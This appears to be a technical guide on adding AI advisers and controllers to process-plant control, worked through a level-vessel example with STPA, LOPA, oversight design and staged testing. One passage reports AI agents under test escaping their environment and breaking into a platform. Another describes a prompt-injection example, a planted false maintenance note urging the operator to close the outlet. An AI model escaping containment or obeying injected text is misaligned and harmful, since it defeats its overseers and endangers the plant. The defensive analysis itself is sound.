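Abbas and colleagues state in their summary that advice increased situation awareness, but their results show lower scores on both measures. Observers gave higher scores to participants who acknowledged the AI advice more often. Some of the observers' questions were about the advice, so anyone who had read it had an advantage.

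### When advice and written procedures ran side by side

Participants in group 4 had the AI advice and the full written procedures on the same screen, and could use either or both. Using eye-tracking, Abbas and colleagues found that some participants looked almost only at the advice, others used only the procedures, and some checked one against the other.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that participants who tried to follow both the procedure and the advice sometimes became confused and thought that the two contradicted each other. The advice was a shortened version of the procedure, adapted to the current state of the plant. The confused participants then did worse, lost trust in the advice and stopped using it. The researchers give no counts, so it is unclear how common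 this was.

Other participants never reached a contradiction. Several did not immediately notice the advice. Some skipped crucial steps while using it and failed to solve the problem. Others could not tell whether their actions were having any effect, concluded that they had none, and switched to another procedure, sometimes the wrong one.

The same confusion could easily arise on the vessel. The written procedure for a high level would probably be to open the outlet valve by hand, while the advice about the faulty transmitter is to leave the loop in automatic. Each is right for the fault it was written for. The advice should therefore name the procedure it departs from and give the reason, for example: "Do not open the valve by hand as in step 3, because the loop will cancel the change." It should also list the steps it has left out. Managers need to decide beforehand which document to follow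 if the two still disagree, because an operator dealing with a fault is in no position to decide.

The display should show any delay in the process on a separate line. Participants found instructions to wait unhelpful when the procedure gave no time, and they were tempted to act again at once. After the vessel's operator opens the outlet by 4 points in the slow fault, the screen could show "Level should stop rising within 90 s" and count down. If the level is still rising at 3 cm a minute after two minutes, the display should withdraw the advice, because the valve may be stuck or the surplus may have changed.

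### Showing what the automation is doing

Besides giving advice, a controller can inform the operator through a display that shows the automation's responsibilities, its goals and what it is currently doing. Designers call this transparency. They hope it will help operators understand the plant better and notice problems sooner.

Skraaning and Jamieson tested the idea in three experiments on nuclear plant simulators. Operators benefited when the displays showed what automatic controls were doing to individual pieces of equipment. The benefit did not recur in the third experiment, which extended the principle to automation that ran much more of the plant.

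One plausible explanation is the amount of information involved. A single controller has a target, an output and perhaps a limit, which fit beside the valve on the ordinary process display. Plant-wide automation adjusts many pieces of equipment to meet several goals, so a full account of its activity becomes another thing to monitor. The operator may also have less reason to look at that account when the automation is doing most of the work.

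For the vessel, this favours a small addition to the existing display over a separate window about the AI. The level trend could include a dotted line for the predicted level, and the valve symbol could show the loop's output and the operator's correction as two numbers. With the faulty transmitter, an operator who saw "+10 by hand, −10 by loop" could tell without an explanation why the valve was still at 50 per cent.

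### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. An operator's acceptance rate does not measure either. Suppose a controller makes 400 recommendations, of which 380 are right. One operator accepts exactly those 380. Another, without checking, accepts 95 per cent of the right recommendations and 95 per cent of the wrong ones. Both operators accept 95 per cent of the recommendations overall, but the first makes no mistakes, while the second makes 38 by accepting 19 wrong recommendations and rejecting 19 right ones.

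A plant therefore has to count accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice separately. Since wrong advice should be rare in service, most of the evidence about over-reliance has to come from exercises in which trainers deliberately insert it. Participants in the formaldehyde experiment often under-relied on the AI, but the experiment included no wrong advice, so it could not measure how often they would have accepted it.

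In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, participants had to remove faulty products, first alone and then with an alarm system. Half of them had a system that was better at telling good products from faulty ones, and half of each group learned after every decision whether they had been right. A plant trainer could copy this design to see whether people rely less on a weaker aid, as they should, and whether feedback helps them do so. However, the task was to judge the lengths of bars in a picture, so the results are weak evidence about how operators diagnose problems in a plant. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a more realistic test for power grids, in which experienced people work in a replica of a utility's control room.

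The most direct way to reduce over-reliance is to keep the "accept" button inactive until the operator has checked a source that the controller did not use, such as the vessel's gauge. A second click on the same screen would add a delay but no new information. Advice should also list the evidence against it, and training should include examples of advice that is convincing but wrong.

As a stronger measure, Amazu and colleagues recommend letting operators work on the problem first and open the AI's advice if they feel unable to solve it. This should keep operators thinking about the plant, and it would address Bainbridge's worry that people who only follow advice get no practice. However, the experiment did not test this approach, and participants overlooked advice even when it was on the screen. An operator who has settled on the wrong diagnosis may also feel no need for help.

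A compromise for the vessel's slow fault is to show the evidence at once and the recommendation two minutes later. The operator would see that inflow exceeds outflow by 0.002 cubic metres per second, and would have time to practise forming an opinion before reading the recommendation. If the remaining steps still take 330 s, the level peaks at about 1.28 m instead of 1.22 m, well below the alarm. In a fault with only 900 s left, the same delay would carry the level past the alarm.

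Under-reliance needs different remedies because its causes are often practical. Operators ignore advice that they do not see, that conflicts with the procedure, or that has been wrong too often. The formaldehyde study added a purple button that turned white when participants acknowledged the advice, but many still forgot to press it. Showing advice in a fixed place on the main display may work better than signalling it with a colour on a side screen. The main display should also show how often the controller has been right, for example "12 of the last 15 transmitter warnings were correct", so that operators can base their trust on its record.

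Increasing operators' trust in the AI is a poor goal in itself. Abbas and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI more also reacted faster, and that those who followed its recommended values more closely recovered sooner. But the advice suited the faults in the test, so following it was bound to look good. If a level transmitter failed and the controller misdiagnosed the fault as surplus inflow, the operators who trusted the AI most would be the quickest to open the wrong valve.

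### Language models as advisers

The formaldehyde adviser can recommend only actions that its designers put in the network, whereas a language model can discuss causes that nobody listed and answer follow-up questions. But a language model can also invent a reading or recommend adjusting a valve that does not exist, so engineers try to separate the diagnosis from the explanation.

Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has done this with a diagnostic program called PRO-AID. The program compares sensor readings with the physical relationships that should hold between them and works out which faults could explain a mismatch. A symbolic layer handles the results as explicit facts and rules and passes them to a language model, which explains them in ordinary words. In a demonstration on a molten-salt test facility, the combined system linked a diagnosed fault to the sensor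 data behind it and answered questions about it. The demonstration did not measure whether operators made better decisions with the explanations.

On the vessel, such an arrangement could work in three steps:

1. An ordinary program calculates the flow balance, lists the faults that fit and selects the permitted actions.
2. The language model receives only these results and writes the message.
3. Another program compares every number, instrument and action in the message with the original results. If anything differs, the screen shows a fixed template instead.

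The last step resembles the formaldehyde adviser's rule of showing an exact value only if it falls within a checked range. This step would catch a message that put the true level at 1.5 m, but might not catch one that left out the possibility of a flow meter error or changed "may read low" to "has failed". Each number in such a message would be correct, but the operator would lose the reason to check the gauge. The alternative cause and the disproving observation should therefore be compulsory fields that the ordinary program fills in and the language model cannot shorten or reword.

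Fluent text also takes time to read. At 200 words a minute, a 300-word explanation takes 90 s, half of the 180 s assumed for checking the advice on the vessel. A model that answers in two sentences and gives more detail only when asked would leave the operator more of that time to check the instruments.

Checked advice is hardest to keep separate from unchecked answers when the operator asks follow-up questions. Suppose the operator asks whether the vessel might be leaking, but the diagnostic program does not include leaks in its list of faults. If the language model answers from general knowledge, it may produce a sensible paragraph that looks exactly like the checked advice above it. The display should mark such an answer as unchecked and should not place a button beside it that can move a valve. The operator can still follow up on the idea by sending somebody to look under the vessel.

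## Analysing the hazards and counting the safeguards

The vessel now has rules for who may move the outlet valve and a format for the controller's advice. Its designers still have to look for dangerous situations that the rules miss, and estimate how often all the safeguards would fail together. They can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for the search and layer of protection analysis (LOPA) for the estimate.

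### Finding unsafe commands

Traditional hazard analysis looks mostly for parts that can fail. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it can also find accidents in which every part works as intended, like the reactor explosion at Moerdijk. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which concerns AI support for operators, recommends using STPA alongside the traditional techniques. AI adds complicated interactions between equipment, people and working practices that those techniques can miss.

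*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. In the first, the analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The vessel has three hazards: liquid leaves through the top, the vessel runs empty and gas enters the outlet line, or the downstream tank overflows. The alarm and the trip protect only against liquid leaving through the top.

The second step is a model of who controls what, and with what information.

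| Party | Can change | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Outlet valve, setpoint, loop mode | Level transmitter, flow meters, gauge, telephone |
| Semi-autonomous controller | Outlet valve | Level transmitter, flow meters |
| PI loop | Outlet valve | Level transmitter |
| Upstream operator | Inflow | Instruments on the upstream unit, telephone |
| Safety instrumented system | Inlet shut-off valve | Its own level sensor |

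Three parties can move the outlet valve, and all three normally use the same level transmitter.

In the third step, the analyst looks for commands that would be unsafe in some situation. The *STPA Handbook*, as quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), gives four ways this can happen. Thomas then turns each unsafe command into a requirement about what a controller "shall" or "shall not" do. The results for the command "open the outlet valve" might be as follows.

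| Why the command is unsafe | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | Nobody opens the valve in the fast fault | The controller shall open the valve when 900 s or less remain before the trip |
| It causes a hazard | The controller opens the valve while the downstream tank is nearly full | The controller shall not open the valve while the tank's high-level signal is on |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The operator enters a correction just after the controller has made it | The control system shall reject commands based on expired advice |
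| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The valve stays 40 points wider open after the surplus has ended | The controller shall return the valve to its earlier position as the surplus falls |

The first two requirements conflict if a fast fault happens while the downstream tank is nearly full. Opening the outlet would overflow the tank, and leaving the outlet alone would fill the vessel. The designers should resolve this by having the control system stop the inflow before the level reaches the trip.

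The last step is to work out how each unsafe command could come about. The controller might open the valve into a full tank because the tank has no level transmitter, the transmitter's signal has failed, or somebody disabled the signal for maintenance. These causes need different remedies, so a requirement that covers only the first would leave the other two in place.

This step also shows that the trip itself can create a hazard. Suppose the loop is in manual, with the outlet at its usual 50 per cent, when the trip closes the inlet at 2.0 m. Liquid keeps leaving at 0.025 cubic metres per second, so the 8 cubic metres in the vessel run out in a little over five minutes, even though nothing has failed. The vessel therefore needs a low-level trip with its own sensor and its own valve on the outlet, set at 0.5 m, for example.

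### Commands that are dangerous only in combination

Opening the outlet by 4 points is the right response to the slow fault, so an analyst who considers one command at a time may not notice that two such commands drain the vessel. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin's 2024 doctoral thesis, extends STPA to find unsafe combinations of commands. Analysts using the extension, STPA-Teaming, look in particular for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority.

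If the operator, the controller, the PI loop and the upstream operator can each raise the level, lower it or do nothing, there are 81 combinations of actions, even ignoring timing. Kopeikin's procedure keeps the number manageable by starting with a more abstract description. For the vessel, an analyst could first ask what happens if nobody, one party or several parties correct the surplus, and then name the parties only for the cases that turn out to be dangerous.

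| Problem | Unsafe combination | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The operator waits for the controller to act, but the controller has lost its flow signal and can only give advice | The screen shall show who will act next and when, and an alarm shall sound within 10 s if the controller can no longer act |
| Overlap | The controller, the operator and the upstream unit each correct the whole surplus | The control system shall withdraw its advice once anybody corrects the surplus, and shall display every correction in force |
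| Transfer | The night operator takes the valve back, which locks the controller out. The day operator does not know this, and nobody acts in the next fast fault | The main display shall show the lockout, and the incoming operator shall confirm or end it at the start of the shift |
| Mismatch | Managers hold the operator responsible for the level, but the controller moves the valve before the operator can check | Managers shall make the engineers who set the controller's limits responsible for the fast response |

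The transfer problem is a side effect of the vessel's rule against repeated interventions by the controller. The vessel has no fast response until someone remembers the lockout.

Authority mismatches are common when machines take over work for which people remain responsible. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA paper on electric aircraft, point out that the responsible person then has the extra task of monitoring the machine. They describe a computer simulation of a drone delivery service in which one vehicle had a failing battery. The researchers varied who had which information and when monitoring happened. None of the arrangements detected the problem perfectly, and monitoring added to everybody's workload. A design that relies on the operator to supervise the controller therefore has to give the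 operator enough time and information to do so, and allow for the possibility that supervision fails.

Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but any second analysis might have found something new, and Kopeikin had invented the method.

Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) tried a related extension, STPA-Coordination, with working operators on a Norwegian course for people who fly several drones at once (*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*). The trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from an equal, particularly when switching roles, and this delayed their work. The paper gives no counts. A plant could guard against the same confusion by labelling every message on the operator's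 screen as advice, a request or an order, and showing who sent it.

### Multiplying the safeguards

STPA produces requirements but no probabilities. LOPA starts with how often a fault happens and multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails:

accidents per year = faults per year × P₁ × P₂ × …

where each P is the probability that one safeguard fails when the plant needs it.

Suppose the vessel has a surplus-inflow fault once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to stop the rise in 1 case out of 10, and the shutdown system fails in 1 case out of 100. The result is

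0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents per year

or one overflow in 10,000 years. The company compares this with the frequency it has decided to tolerate.

The fault could instead be a level transmitter that sticks at 1.0 m, also once in ten years. The alarm uses that transmitter and stays silent. If the controller's advice depends on it as well, the operator has no warning and cannot count as a safeguard. Only the shutdown system remains:

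0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents per year

This is ten times as many accidents, although the vessel has the same equipment and staff. Advice based on the flow meters could restore some of the operator's credit, because a stuck level transmitter does not affect those meters.

The operator's credit also depends on how fast the fault develops. Neogi and colleagues argue that designers should not rely on a pilot's response if the pilot lacks the time, awareness or skill to make it. If a fifth of the vessel's inflow faults develop so fast that the operator almost always responds too late, the operator's average chance of failure rises from 10 to 28 per cent. The vessel would then overflow about once in 3,600 years instead of once in 10,000.

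### When safeguards count as independent

Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is valid only if the failure of one safeguard does not make the failure of another more likely. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) states that the safeguards must be independent of each other and of the event that starts the accident. When they are not, the analyst should use a fault tree, which traces the accident back to its basic causes and counts a shared cause only once.

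An engineer can test whether safeguards are independent by listing the sensor, computer, valve, power supply, network and staff that each one needs. On the vessel, the operator's and controller's responses both need the outlet valve, so both fail if it jams. The trip shares nothing with them, as long as nobody connects it to the same network or lets one maintenance error affect both sensors.

Savings on equipment can remove independence without anyone noticing. Suppose the company decides to protect against a stuck transmitter by taking the high-level alarm from the trip's sensor, which avoids buying another one. If that sensor causes half of the trip's failures, then in 5 cases out of 1,000 both the alarm and the trip fail because of it. Adding the cases in which they fail separately gives

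0.1 × (0.005 + 0.0005) = 0.00055 accidents per year

This is better than the 0.001 with no working alarm, but more than five times the 0.0001 that a separate sensor would give.

### Adding the controller to the calculation

A controller that opens the outlet valve shares a cause of failure with the operator, because a jammed valve defeats both. Suppose the controller, like the operator, fails in 1 fault out of 10. If their failures were independent, adding it as a third safeguard would cut the accident frequency tenfold, to 0.00001 per year. But if a jammed valve causes a fifth of each one's failures, both fail together in 2.65 per cent of faults, not 1 per cent. The frequency is then 0.0000265 per year, about a quarter of what it would be without the controller.

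But a controller that can move the valve can also start a fault. If it wrongly closes the outlet a little once in ten years, leaving only the operator and the trip to respond, it adds 0.0001 accidents per year, which makes the total higher than it was without the controller. The vessel is safer overall only if the controller makes this mistake less than once in about 14 years. If it closes the valve so far that the operator has no time to respond, the limit becomes once in about 136 years. No short trial could demonstrate such a low rate, so it is better to prevent the controller from closing the valve further than it found it.

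An advisory controller cannot start a fault in this way, but it can change how often the operator fails. Suppose the operator fails in 10 per cent of faults without advice. The advice is right in nine faults out of ten, and in those it halves the operator's failure rate to 5 per cent. When the advice is wrong, the operator follows it half the time and fails. The overall failure rate is then 9.5 per cent, so an analyst who counted the adviser and the operator as two safeguards would greatly overstate the improvement.

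### Wen's calculation for people and AI

Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, used LOPA to estimate the combined reliability of people and AI on a separator that could burst from excess pressure. The calculation has four safeguards:

| Safeguard | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Ordinary control system | 0.01 |
| Operator's response to the alarm | 0.1 |
| Safety instrumented system | 0.01 |
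| Manual shutdown | 0.01 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 1 accident per 10 million deviations. Wen assumes that a deviation is always present, so this is a probability for each deviation, not a number of accidents per year.

The result depends heavily on treating the two human actions as independent, but the same operator who missed or misunderstood the alarm then has to shut the plant down by hand. The 0.01 chance of failing to do so is also a typical value for trained people under no stress, and it is hard to believe an operator would be unstressed after the control system and the automatic shutdown have both failed. If an operator who has mishandled the alarm also fails to shut the plant down half the time, the probability is 50 times higher, at 5 in a million.

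Wen also built a Bayesian network, a model that can represent dependencies between causes, and obtained a range from 7.6 in a million to 1.1 in 10,000. Even the lower end is 76 times the LOPA result. For unexplained reasons, however, the plant in this network reaches the point of needing a manual shutdown less often in the worst case than in the best, even though none of the failure probabilities Wen entered is lower for the worst case.

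Wen compares these results with an earlier study of the same separator that left people out and found a failure probability of 8.15 in 10,000. Wen concludes that people compensate significantly for failures of AI. However, the earlier study's component figures give about 0.013 for the control system and 0.061 for the shutdown system, while Wen assumed 0.01 for each. These lower equipment figures account for a factor of about eight in the difference between the results. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from multiplying the two human probabilities that Wen assumed, so the calculation cannot be evidence for those probabilities.

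Here too, Wen's "AI" means conventional control, alarm and shutdown systems, and the study does not cover machine-learning controllers. Its figures therefore do not justify adding a learned controller or a language model to a plant.

### Limits that the controller cannot change

If the controller checks its own commands, the same software fault can produce a bad command and approve it. An update to the controller can also change the limits used for the check. The limits therefore belong in separate equipment that the controller has no permission to alter.

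Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, describes confining an AI controller by restricting its inputs and outputs. Engineers can then test it for its intended use, and conventional back-up systems deal with the consequences if it fails. The claim that the plant is safe therefore depends on those systems. Bye gives the example of a machine-learning controller for a tank level in the chemical industry, where an ordinary controller would not work. It performed well after training, but Bye would still want anything similar to be confined before it was used in a nuclear plant.

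On the vessel, the ordinary control system could check every command from the AI controller against these rules:

- The controller can write only to the outlet valve.
- It can open the valve by up to 20 points, or by 40 if the control system's own comparison of the level trend and the flow meters also shows a surplus.
- It can never close the valve beyond the position in which it found it.
- The control system rejects commands based on data more than 10 s old.
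- If the controller stops sending a regular signal, the PI loop takes over from the present valve position.
- The operator's "off" switch blocks the commands in the control system, so it works even if the controller has frozen.

These limits reduce the harm from a bad command but do not make every permitted command safe. If a false reading makes the controller open the valve by 20 points, the level falls from 1.0 to 0.5 m in 200 s, and the low-level trip still has to stop the fall.

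Telling a language model to stay within limits is weaker protection, because the model may still be able to do what its instructions forbid. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their permitted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three months later, US agencies published voluntary guidance urging AI developers to strengthen the controls around test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). A plant owner can apply the same principle by giving the controller no network route to equipment it does not need.

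### False data and write access

Attackers can reach a plant's equipment through an AI controller or mislead the controller with false data. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies in seven countries, warns that someone could manipulate an AI system's data or software to bypass safety measures. "Operational technology" means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance also mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process. In the vessel example, an attacker might plant a false maintenance note with the claim that the level transmitter reads high and a recommendation to close the outlet.

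False measurements are harder to notice when they agree with each other. An attacker who changes only the level reading creates a mismatch with both flow meters, but changing all three readings can make a rising level look steady to the operator and the controller. The gauge beside the vessel would still show the true level, as would the trip's sensor if the attacker cannot reach it. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses.

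The amount of access the controller needs depends mostly on whether it only advises. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way back in. An advisory controller can work this way, with its recommendations shown on a separate screen. A semi-autonomous controller adds a security risk because it needs a route for its commands to reach the valve, and an attacker who takes over the controller can use the same route. CISA also wants the logs to identify the AI system separately from people and other machines.

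Attackers are already using AI to write attack scripts for a common family of industrial controllers, according to a US government warning reported in *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). But many attacks succeed with simpler methods. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that recent attacks affected hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices should not have been connected to the internet, and some had default passwords or none.

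An attack also invalidates the LOPA calculation, which assumes that safeguards fail by chance. Somebody who controls the engineering computer might silence the alarm, mislead the controller and disable the trip on the same afternoon. If one computer can change all three, the calculated figure of one accident in 10,000 years does not apply to an attack.

### What current rules require

No single rule covers an AI controller in a process plant, so designers have to combine general safety law, industry standards and newer rules on AI.

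IEC 61511, the main international standard on safety instrumented systems for process plants, lets a company claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk for a safeguard that runs in the ordinary control system. The same cap applies to an AI controller that works through that system, unless engineers build it to the full requirements for safety equipment, which would be very difficult for a learned model. In the United States, the federal process safety management rule requires plants that hold more than set quantities of hazardous chemicals to analyse their hazards, review the analysis at least every five years, and follow a written procedure for changes. Giving an advisory AI permission to move a valve would normally be such a change.

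Standards written for AI are less mature. CISA notes that the existing ones mostly concern office and business computing. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) lists ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, a specification on the safety of AI-based systems, as a committee draft, so nobody can yet certify a controller against a final version.

Nuclear regulators apply their existing safety requirements, including the British 30-minute rule and the American time analysis, whatever technology a plant uses. Bye argues that this should continue, and that the automatic systems that shut a reactor down do not seem ready for AI. Nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million, while developers may be pleased with a language model that answers correctly 94 per cent of the time. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes a 553-page proposal that may soon change American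 licensing rules, but it has no legal force until the regulator adopts a final version.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in certain regulated products, they start in 2028.

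Annex III includes critical infrastructure, but not every plant. The 2024 text covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and in road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. A controller that prevents an overflow at a power station could qualify, but one at a plant that makes only chemicals may not. The amendment also clarified the Act's scope, so a company should check the current wording before deciding whether its controller qualifies.

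The high-risk duties include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The vessel's "off" switch and confirmed takeover would help to meet the oversight duty, but not all of it, because an operator who cannot tell that the controller is wrong has no reason to use them. Bye asks whether there can be human oversight without human insight, and notes that it is unclear when a plant has met the requirement.

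CISA's guidance is voluntary but the most specific on industrial control. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, and that plants should limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. Every AI function should also be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

The vessel's fast fault seems to conflict with this advice, because no operator has time to approve the move. But CISA also tells owners to check whether established technology would do the job before they choose AI. For this fault it would, because a fixed rule in the ordinary control system can compare the flows and the level trend and open the valve by 20 or 40 points. Engineers can test every branch of that rule. The AI controller can then be purely advisory and help with the slow faults, where the operator has time to question its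 diagnosis.

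## Testing the arrangement and supervising it in service

The vessel's AI adviser for slow faults is harder to test than the fixed rule for the fast fault, because nobody can list all the situations in which its advice might change. The outcome also depends on what the operator does with that advice. A plant therefore has to test the operator and controller together, and extend the controller's influence in steps.

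### Six stages

Each stage in the table brings the controller closer to the real plant or gives it more authority. The numbers are assumptions for the vessel. The owner should set them before a stage begins, because a team that has spent six months on a trial has strong reasons to call it a success.

| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Historical data | The controller finds every known fault in records kept out of its training, with at most two false detections a shift | It misses a fault or recommends a forbidden move |
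| Simulator with real crews | Crews do at least as well with the controller as without it, even when it fails | A run reveals a hazard that the analysis left out |
| Shadow mode | Six months, including a start-up, pass with every answer inside 30 s and every disagreement with the operator explained | False detections exceed two a shift, or live data differ from the test data |
| Advice only | For six months, operators check the gauge before at least 95 per cent of approvals | An operator follows wrong advice and the level passes an alarm |
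| Action within narrow limits | A year passes without a harmful move or a late takeover | The controller makes a fault worse, or its "off" switch does not work |
| Action within wider limits | No further stage; the owner reviews the evidence every year | Any of these problems occurs, or somebody changes the model, a sensor or the valve |

A controller may have to go back several stages at once. If operators approve wrong advice because its wording is confusing, the team can correct the wording in the simulator, but a controller that misinterprets a sensor has to return to historical data. The vessel's adviser can stay at the fourth stage permanently because the fixed rule covers the fast fault.

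### Historical data

Replaying old plant records through the controller quickly exposes missed faults, false detections and poor handling of missing data. The Japanese control-system company Yokogawa (2022) reports that before its AI took over part of a distillation column, engineers used past data this way to check whether the control was stable and what the AI did when problems occurred.

Records cannot show what the plant would have done under the controller's advice. Suppose an operator once stopped a slow rise in level by opening the outlet 10 points, and the controller now recommends 4. The record contains only the level that followed the 10 points. An engineer can calculate the level that would have followed 4, but the test then depends on the accuracy of that calculation.

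Most records also contain few faults. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads research on AI control at Purdue University's small reactor, notes that a shortage of abnormal data can limit how well a program learns to detect attacks and faults. Simulations can supply more examples, but a model trained on a simulation adds its own errors to the simulation's. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that predicts how neutrons are distributed in the same reactor. Its predictions differed by 3.6 per cent on average from the simulation that produced its training data. Against measurements made with gold foils, however, the simulation's average error was 6.8 per cent and the AI model's was 17.8 per cent.

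### Four trials with real crews

Simulator trials can show how crews use the controller during dangerous faults without putting anyone at risk. The trials should mix faults with uneventful runs and cases where the controller gives good advice, in random order, so that crews don't learn to expect something to go wrong every time. Some crews should face the same faults without the controller.

A good test of whether operators catch wrong advice makes the advice appear to work. Suppose the PI loop is in manual and the true level is steady at 1.0 m, but the transmitter drifts upwards by 3 cm a minute. The trainers have the adviser diagnose a surplus inflow and recommend opening the outlet by 4 points. If the operator agrees, the true level falls by 3 cm a minute, which cancels the drift. The reading stops rising, as predicted, while the vessel drains to its low-level trip in under 17 minutes.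 Only an operator who checks the gauge or notices that the flow meters showed no surplus will avoid the trip.

To simulate a silent failure, the trainers freeze the adviser, leaving its last message, "Level normal", on the screen, and then start the slow fault. The alarm still sounds at 800 s. If crews with the frozen adviser respond later than crews who never had one, they have come to depend on the adviser.

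The trainers can test late handovers from a controller that acts by itself by varying the level at which it returns control to the crew during the slow fault. With the wide spread of response times used earlier and the same 120 s for display and valve movement, the expected share of late responses is 3.7 per cent for a handover at 1.2 m, 6.6 per cent at 1.4 m and 22 per cent at 1.7 m. If the crews do much worse than this, the time budget is too optimistic.

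In the alarm flood, 40 alarms arrive from another unit while the slow fault develops on the vessel. The trainers record whether the operator notices the advice and how long the adviser takes to answer when it has more to process. One group should have alarms coloured by priority and no AI, because that cheaper change helped more with failures in the formaldehyde experiment.

Small trials usually reveal common weaknesses but often miss rare ones. If 20 per cent of crews would follow the wrong advice about the drifting transmitter, a trial with eight crews has an 83 per cent chance of including at least one that does. If only 5 per cent would, the chance is 34 per cent.

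Instructors need a long time to write many different scenarios, and AI may soon help. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that the AI company Nuclearn and the simulator supplier GSE Solutions plan to let instructors describe scenarios in ordinary language. Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to build decision support for operators. If one company supplies both the adviser and the software that writes its tests, both may omit the same faults, so the plant's own staff should write at least the trials in which the adviser gives wrong advice.

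Simulator trials leave out faults that nobody has imagined, and the crews in them expect trouble, unlike an operator at four in the morning after months without a fault.

### Why shadow mode cannot test the operator

In shadow mode, the controller runs on live plant data, and its outputs are recorded but not sent to the plant. This is the first test with the plant's real noise, missing values and delays. Theos and colleagues found such problems at Purdue, where an ultrasonic sensor gave occasional false readings because nearby objects reflected its signal. They moved the sensor and filtered its output.

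They also found that the total time for the chain matters more than the speed of each program. Each of the three processes they timed met the system's one-second update limit, but encrypted communication takes an average of 390 milliseconds (ms), which leaves 610 ms for everything else. The calculation behind the three-dimensional picture of the neutrons was fast enough, but the picture itself sometimes took longer than 610 ms to appear. On the vessel, a similar delay could mean that the advice the operator reads is older than the level displayed with it.

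Shadow mode can also show how often the controller would have been right, if engineers determine the true cause of each upset afterwards. Agreement with the operator does not show that the controller was right, because both may have relied on the same faulty transmitter.

But the operator in shadow mode works as if the controller did not exist. Once the advice appears on the screen, the operator may check fewer instruments, wait for a recommendation before acting, or drop a correct diagnosis that the controller contradicts. The chance that the pair fails is

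P(failure) = P(right) × P(operator fails | right advice) + P(wrong) × P(operator fails | wrong advice)

Shadow mode measures how often the advice is right and how often the operator fails without it. It provides no data on the two conditional probabilities, because the operator does not see the advice.

In the hazard calculation, the operator failed in 10 per cent of faults when working alone and in 5 per cent when given correct advice. The advice was correct nine times out of ten. If operators given wrong advice fail only when they follow it, and they follow it one time in five, the operator and controller together fail in 6.5 per cent of faults. If they follow it nine times in ten, the combined failure rate is 13.5 per cent, which is worse than the operator alone. The shadow-mode records would be identical in both cases.

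Advice also changes how a fault develops. In shadow mode, an operator who waits for the alarm lets the level reach 1.4 m every time. With early advice, the level may never pass 1.22 m, so the controller has to assess a partly corrected fault, a condition that did not occur in the trial.

### From advice to action

The advice-only stage is the first to show how operators use the controller on ordinary shifts, with real interruptions and consequences. But it provides little evidence about wrong advice. If the vessel has six upsets in six months and one recommendation in ten is wrong, the operators have a 53 per cent chance of never receiving a wrong one.

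Operators can also hide a controller's faults by using its advice sensibly. Suppose the controller recalculates every 10 s and does not account for the 90 s the valve takes to affect the level. In the slow fault, it recommends moving the valve another 4 points each time. An operator enters the first 4 points, waits, and sees the level stop rising. If the controller operated the valve directly, it would send nine such commands, totalling 36 points, before the first had any effect.

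This is a good reason to begin automatic action within narrow limits. If the controller can open the valve by only 5 points in total, it can still cancel the slow fault, and an unnecessary opening would lower the level by less than 4 cm a minute at worst. The trial does not test how the controller would use 20 or 40 points, so the team should return to the simulator before widening the limit. A new limit also changes what an operator has to undo after a takeover.

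### What 300 successes prove

A controller that has never failed may simply have had few chances to fail. If it meets n independent demands without a failure, the highest failure probability p that is still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3 ÷ n

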